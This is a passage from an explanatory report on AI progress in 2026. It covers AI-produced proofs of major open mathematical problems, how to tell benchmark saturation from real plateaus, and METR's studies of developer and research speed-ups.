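An ideal method would take linear time, so doubling the number of cables would only about double the running time. No method could be fundamentally faster, because any method has to read every price. Computer scientists already had a method that usually runs in linear time by making random choices, but for decades they failed to find one that doesn't depend on chance.

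Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a proof on 23 November. In a statement quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in a blog post that month, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify the argument, simplify it and make it clearer.

Another result in computer science improved quickly after its first release. In October, OpenAI published a method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in very slightly fewer steps than the standard n log n. For a billion data points, the saving is less than one step in a trillion, and Aaronson didn't expect anyone to use the method soon (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved that, in the standard model, about n√(log n) steps are enough and no method can do better. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*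 (Maier, 2026) describes this second result, which has a Lean proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory

The most famous problem solved was the Riemann hypothesis, which says where a certain function equals zero and so determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's October release contained a partial result, which showed that the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most about x^(7/8). The full hypothesis reduces this to about x^(1/2), so for x = 10²⁴ the possible error falls from about 10²¹ to about 10¹². On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

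OpenAI's release of 26 October also included a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This solves half of a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem. The other half, about the mass of the lightest particle in the theory, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof that month, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in the committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof depends on.

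### Ability or more attempts

OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 90% of the 4,000 problems it tried in the run-up to October, so it may have succeeded on the others mainly because it tried so many. A mathematician who spent one working day on each of the 4,000 problems would need about 16 years. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computation behind a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, trying every problem once would have cost OpenAI $400,000 to $4 million.

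Extra attempts help little with a long proof. Suppose a proof needs 20 ideas and a solver has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The solver will get all 20 about once in a million attempts, and a thousand times as many attempts would only be enough for a proof that needs 30. If the chance for each idea rises to 90%, the solver completes the 20-idea proof about once in eight attempts. Real solvers can also search much more efficiently by noticing a bad idea early and going back, but judging whether a half-finished argument is promising is a large part of mathematical ability.

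Brute force also seems unlikely to explain the Jacobian counterexample. Tao calculates that up to 1,329 coefficients have to cancel, while each of the formula's three parts has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics for the unit distance proof "in one shot". That is impressive, but it was one success from a collection of Erdős problems, and OpenAI's announcement gives no count of the failures.

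It is also hard to judge how much help the models got from people. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results, and a prompt that suggests the right method makes a problem much easier. OpenAI also says that its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis didn't come from its standard procedure, so the typical cost is a poor guide to what that result cost.

### Wider reading and human groundwork

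Some of AI's early successes with open problems came from finding solutions that had already been published. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine Erdős problems, and partial solutions to 11 more. Old solutions also complicate the record of human progress on these problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 entries on the main website for Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old.

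The models can't have found the newer results in the literature, because nobody had published a proof. Reading still matters a great deal, though. Number theorists knew the tools in the unit distance proof well, and Noga Alon, one of the nine people who checked it, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Nobody had connected the two, partly because most experts believed the conjecture and so had little reason to look for a counterexample. A person who had read all of mathematics would also have a huge advantage, and it seems odd not to count that as ability.

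This may be a limited kind of ability, however. Epoch AI wrote in July that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that inventing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. The October result on the zeros of the Riemann function fits the pattern of applying known techniques fairly well, because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Still, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined anyone proving such a strong partial result without proving the whole hypothesis, so combining known methods can evidently achieve much more than experts expected.

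The models also depend more directly on human groundwork. The mathematician Roman Sauer had developed an unusual trick for studying curved spaces, which he used in a paper with Sabine Braun. He told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he was "stunned" to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He and others who developed the method clearly deserve part of the credit for those solutions.

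But every mathematician had access to Sauer's papers and to the theorems behind the unit distance proof, some of which date from the 1960s. Dependence on earlier work therefore doesn't explain why the models found the solutions first, though it makes it harder to predict what AI would achieve in a young field with little groundwork. People have also built on the AI results. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that after the unit distance proof, mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and related techniques solved other important problems within days.

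### What a ranking by fame does to the count

The share of problems solved depends heavily on the list:

| List | How it was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October attempts | about 4,000 open problems | progress on 372 (9%) |
| ProofAtlas top 500 | importance, as judged by language models | 90 in OpenAI's October release (18%) |
| djbinder's top 100 | mentions in papers | 32 resolved in six months (32%) |

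Companies have good reason to aim for famous problems, because solving them brings far more publicity. A ranking by mentions could therefore make AI look better at mathematics in general than it is. Such a list may also count one advance several times. The local smoothing proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture and another central conjecture, so a list containing all three would count that proof as three solutions.

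Fame also has the opposite effect, because more people have usually tried and failed to solve the most-discussed problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs instead of counting mentions, but fame is still one of its criteria. The models may also share a bias towards the kind of mathematics they are good at.

The best reply to these objections is that djbinder applied the same ranking to earlier years. Human mathematicians also preferred famous problems, and their advances also settled several at once, yet they never resolved more than four of the top 100 in a year. Even if half of the 32 were double counted, the remaining 16 would be four times the previous annual record, achieved in half the time.

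Lists of open problems compiled before any were solved would provide better evidence. Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark* includes only problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026, and estimates the probability that each now has a public solution. The cut-off date helps, but someone compiling a list after solutions appear may still favour the problems that those solutions made famous.

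### Choosing good questions

People posed all of the problems described above, and finding a precise question worth answering was already much of the work. OpenAI itself wrote in May that "people choose the problems that matter". Training models to write proofs is also far easier than training them to choose research directions, so models could keep getting better at proving theorems for years with little improvement in research judgment.

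On the other hand, solving a hard problem requires choosing many smaller questions. The unit distance model had to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and then where to look. Alon and colleagues quote a point in its private reasoning where it decided that "number fields deserve a closer look". Number fields turned out to be the key to the solution, so this was a better research decision than most experts had made.

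But the model could check that decision by completing a proof. There is no such test for choosing a whole research program, and mathematicians often disagree about which questions are interesting. Epoch AI quotes Thomas Bloom, who sits on the FrontierMath board, as saying he expects every mathematician to wonder why some of its problems are included. It can also take decades to find out whether a question was fruitful. Erdős asked about unit distances in 1946, and no one learned how much the answer depended on number theory until 80 years later.

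## Telling continued progress from a plateau

The open problems solved in 2026 are good evidence that AI kept improving at proofs, but a proof is unusually easy to check. For most other work the evidence comes as a curve of scores, and a curve usually has more than one explanation. Four of them are worth keeping apart:

- The test is full. Models are still improving, but they have reached the highest score the test allows.
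- Systems have levelled off. New models are no better than the last ones at the work the test stands for.
- Progress continues only on checkable tasks, such as code with tests or formal proofs.
- Progress continues broadly, including on judgment tasks.

They lead to different expectations about evidence other than the original curve:

| Evidence | Test is full | Systems have levelled off | Progress only on checkable tasks | Broad progress |
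|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder test of the same kind | newer models pull ahead | scores stay level | newer models pull ahead if a computer can check the answers | newer models pull ahead |
| Cost of a fixed score | no prediction | may still fall | falls | falls |
| Experts compare outputs without knowing which model made them | newer models win on the tested skill | about even | newer models win on checkable work only | newer models win on both |
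| Judgments scored once the outcome is known | no prediction | no better | no better | better |
| Speed of real work | no prediction | stops rising once people have learned to use AI | rises until the other work takes up most of the time | keeps rising |

Models may keep improving after they reach the maximum score on a test, because the test can't measure gains beyond that point. Rising scores show that a test hasn't reached this limit, but the models' abilities may still have levelled off, since leaked questions can raise scores without making the models better at anything else.

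Cost is the least useful row, because cheaper chips could halve the price of scoring 95% every year even if no new model scored higher. The speed of real work matters most to employers, but it can take years to show which of the last two columns applies. If checkable steps take up 60% of a project and AI makes them instant, the project goes 2.5 times as fast, then gets no faster until AI improves at the other 40%. Before the speedup reaches that limit, it looks just like broad progress.

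### Two invented models

Suppose model A scores 95% on a test with 500 questions, and its successor, B, scores 96%. The answer key is wrong on 4% of the questions, so a flawless model would also score 96%. The one-point gap is smaller than its standard error. All four explanations fit these scores.

Both models then take a harder test of the same kind, with 200 questions and the same harness. A scores 30% and B scores 55%. The gap is about five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. B is better than A at these questions, which rules out a plateau unless B's developer trained it on them. The old test didn't show the difference because both models were already scoring near its maximum. But a computer graded both tests, so the result is equally consistent with broad progress and with progress only on tasks a computer can check.

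A researcher could try to separate those two by collecting 100 research proposals from each model and asking specialists to pick the better one in each pair, without telling them which model wrote which. If they prefer B's proposal in 52 pairs, the 95% interval for their preference runs from about 42% to 62%, so B may be no better or clearly better. With 1,000 pairs, the same 52% preference would give an interval of 49% to 55%, so any improvement that the specialists can recognize would have to be small. To find an improvement they can't recognize, someone would have to run the proposed experiments and see which worked.

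If the two models had scored 30% and 31% on the harder test, a plateau would look much more likely. But the new test might be faulty or need a skill that neither model has, so it would be sensible to try another hard test, written by different people, before concluding that progress has levelled off.

Something very similar happened with Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks done through a computer's command line. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports results for an older and a newer version of the test. Cognition makes coding agents, and SWE-2 is its own model, built by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3.

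| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |

Astra was barely ahead of its predecessor, Sol, on the old version but is more than 20 points ahead on the new one. SWE-2 fell from first of the four to last. As in the invented example, we can rule out levelling off but not either of the last two explanations, because a program scores the tasks. One task is to make a faster version of a software library, which must run at least 5,000 times as fast as the original.

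### Developers with and without AI

The speed of real work is hard to measure even in a randomized trial. From February to June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. METR started a second trial that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the results probably understate the speed-up.

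The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them and doesn't speed up the rest. AI then saves 15% of the developer's time. If the developer withholds two of the three tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving will be about 6%.

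METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. And some developers now worked on something else while an agent ran, so they had trouble reporting how long each task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably more sped up than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. Among other remedies, it proposed giving everyone the same task. It used that design in its later comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, which found a speed-up of 1.8 times.

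Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring the effect, but less reliable, as the first trial showed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the gap between perceived and measured gains.

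Revenue is another possible measure, since customers presumably pay for work they find useful, whether or not a computer can check it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts revenue growth at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in 2026 up to the time of writing. Total growth would have sped up even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's did, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic made up a rising share of the total.

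### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Faster work is less useful if someone has to redo it. When METR (2025) had an agent attempt a few tasks from the first trial, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, is meant to measure that difference. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*) recruited more than 20 open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. The maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each, and wrote down what they would require before accepting a change. Some of these criteria are blocking. A maintainer would refuse any change that failed one, so a solution that does scores zero. Other solutions get a weighted score for things like style, the quality of their tests and whether they stick to the task.

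Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the October version, which has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. This version also puts more weight on what a good programmer would infer without being told. For example, the instructions may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough programmer would fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
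|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

On version 1.1, the eight models that Cognition compares scored around 50%, within 11 points of each other. That could easily have looked like a plateau well below the maximum score. On version 2.0, their scores are spread over 28 points. Cognition has an interest in how its own model, SWE-2, performs, but SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth, so the company is very unlikely to have designed the new version to favour it.

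Even code that maintainers have accepted is an imperfect standard. In 80% of the new tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project adopted. Cognition's reviews often turned up subtle faults in the adopted code, and in one case an agent found a security hole.

Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, so the best score is still rising. But this is only partial evidence of better judgment, because the maintainers wrote down checkable criteria and AI developers can train models on similar ones. The evidence that progress isn't limited to checkable tasks would be stronger if maintainers also preferred the newer models' code in blind comparisons, where they could object to problems that nobody had thought to list.

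### The speed of research at Anthropic

AI research is also real work, and its main product is better models. If AI is speeding up that research, models should improve faster than they used to. METR took this approach in its study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

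The published estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result is the main public support for METR's overall estimate of about 2 (range 1.3 to 3).

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of analysis, which can lower the estimate to as little as 1.1. METR suggests two possible reasons why including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation.

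Including newer, unreleased models strengthens the case and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. These models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace, which Mowshowitz points out is a possible reading of the public models alone.

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to assess, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. To avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic also removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of the redacted evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had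 a colleague without that conflict review the work.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. It expressed more doubt about this in the version it shared only with METR, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

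Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from computing power and better methods. If each had contributed half of the earlier pace, and computing power kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods had contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much effective labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easiest ideas have run out. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

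Anthropic's programming figures imply a smaller effect. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) calculated that if coding had taken half of researchers' time, eight times as much code would imply that AI had multiplied their output by √8, or about 2.8. If half of the new code were padding, the multiplier would be √4, or 2.

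In Cotra's model, multiplying labor by 2.8 would make overall progress only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. These formulas are crude, and the effect has probably grown since the spring because Anthropic's models had improved by October. Still, the gap is a reason to take the lower end of METR's range seriously.

Even a speed-up of 1.3 would be hard to reconcile with a plateau in Anthropic's systems. The study is much less useful for telling broad progress from progress on checkable tasks, because the index consists of well-specified tasks. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

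### Forecasts with a date

Forecasts are a better test than explanations fitted to a curve afterwards, which are easy to produce. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record was then about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised her estimate above that because progress might have sped up.

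She revised the forecast on 5 March, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. One more doubling would reach her median, with ten months left in the year. She didn't take the 12 hours literally because the interval around it was very wide, but Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that should take people more than eight hours. Agents had also completed some precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

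By November, METR's estimate of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about 40 hours, well above Cotra's January median and at the top of her central range. Her median implied about 2.3 doublings in 13 months, but the horizon doubled three times in about ten. The forecast could still be well calibrated, because one result in five should fall above the 80th percentile. The March guess looks somewhat high, since at the doubling time METR reported in November, the horizon would grow from 40 hours in September to only about 80 by the end of December.

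But METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and most of the human completion times for the new ones are estimates. If those estimates were two thirds too high, Astra's horizon would be 24 hours, as Cotra predicted in January. She also warned in March that METR might struggle to build tasks hard enough to measure models through the end of the year.

She also doubted that hours would remain a good unit. A bug that takes an hour to fix is hard to divide among several people, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. An agent that can reliably do two-week jobs might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them up and keeping good notes. Its time horizon could then rise sharply without a comparable increase in ability. One of her colleagues proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need.

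Other forecasts of slower progress have also done badly so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as its best guess, but there was no sign of one by November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. The team's surprise makes it less likely that they found an acceleration because they were looking for one.

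These forecasts also differ in how easy they are to score. "Slowdown" could mean a doubling time of five months or of a year, and people could disagree about which earlier period to compare it with. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had the same difficulty with Anthropic's prediction about when "powerful AI" would arrive. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but had to make the claim more precise before it could be judged true or false. It also wanted intermediate predictions, so that people could check before the deadline whether the forecast was on track.

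A forecast counts as evidence only if the forecaster specifies the quantity, the date and the probabilities before the results are known. The forecaster also has to specify the test version, the harness and the source of any human times, because otherwise a change like METR's can make a wrong forecast look correct. The forecaster should also say whether unreleased models count, since they changed the estimate for Anthropic.

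The apparent trend also depends on how the data are prepared. A company that releases small updates every month can seem to progress faster than one that releases the same improvements once a year. Epoch AI therefore prepares its data in four ways when it looks for an acceleration, and one of them corrects for frequent releases. A forecaster who chooses a method only after seeing the results can often find one that agrees with their forecast.

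The forecaster should also choose a result on which the competing explanations disagree. For example, METR could keep the evaluation designs that Claude Opus 5.5 produced in 2026, give the same assignment to the best public model of December 2027, and have its researchers compare 1,000 pairs of designs without knowing which model made each one. People who think progress continues only on checkable tasks should expect the researchers to prefer the newer designs about half the time. People who expect broad progress should predict a much higher figure and say in advance how high it must be to support their view.
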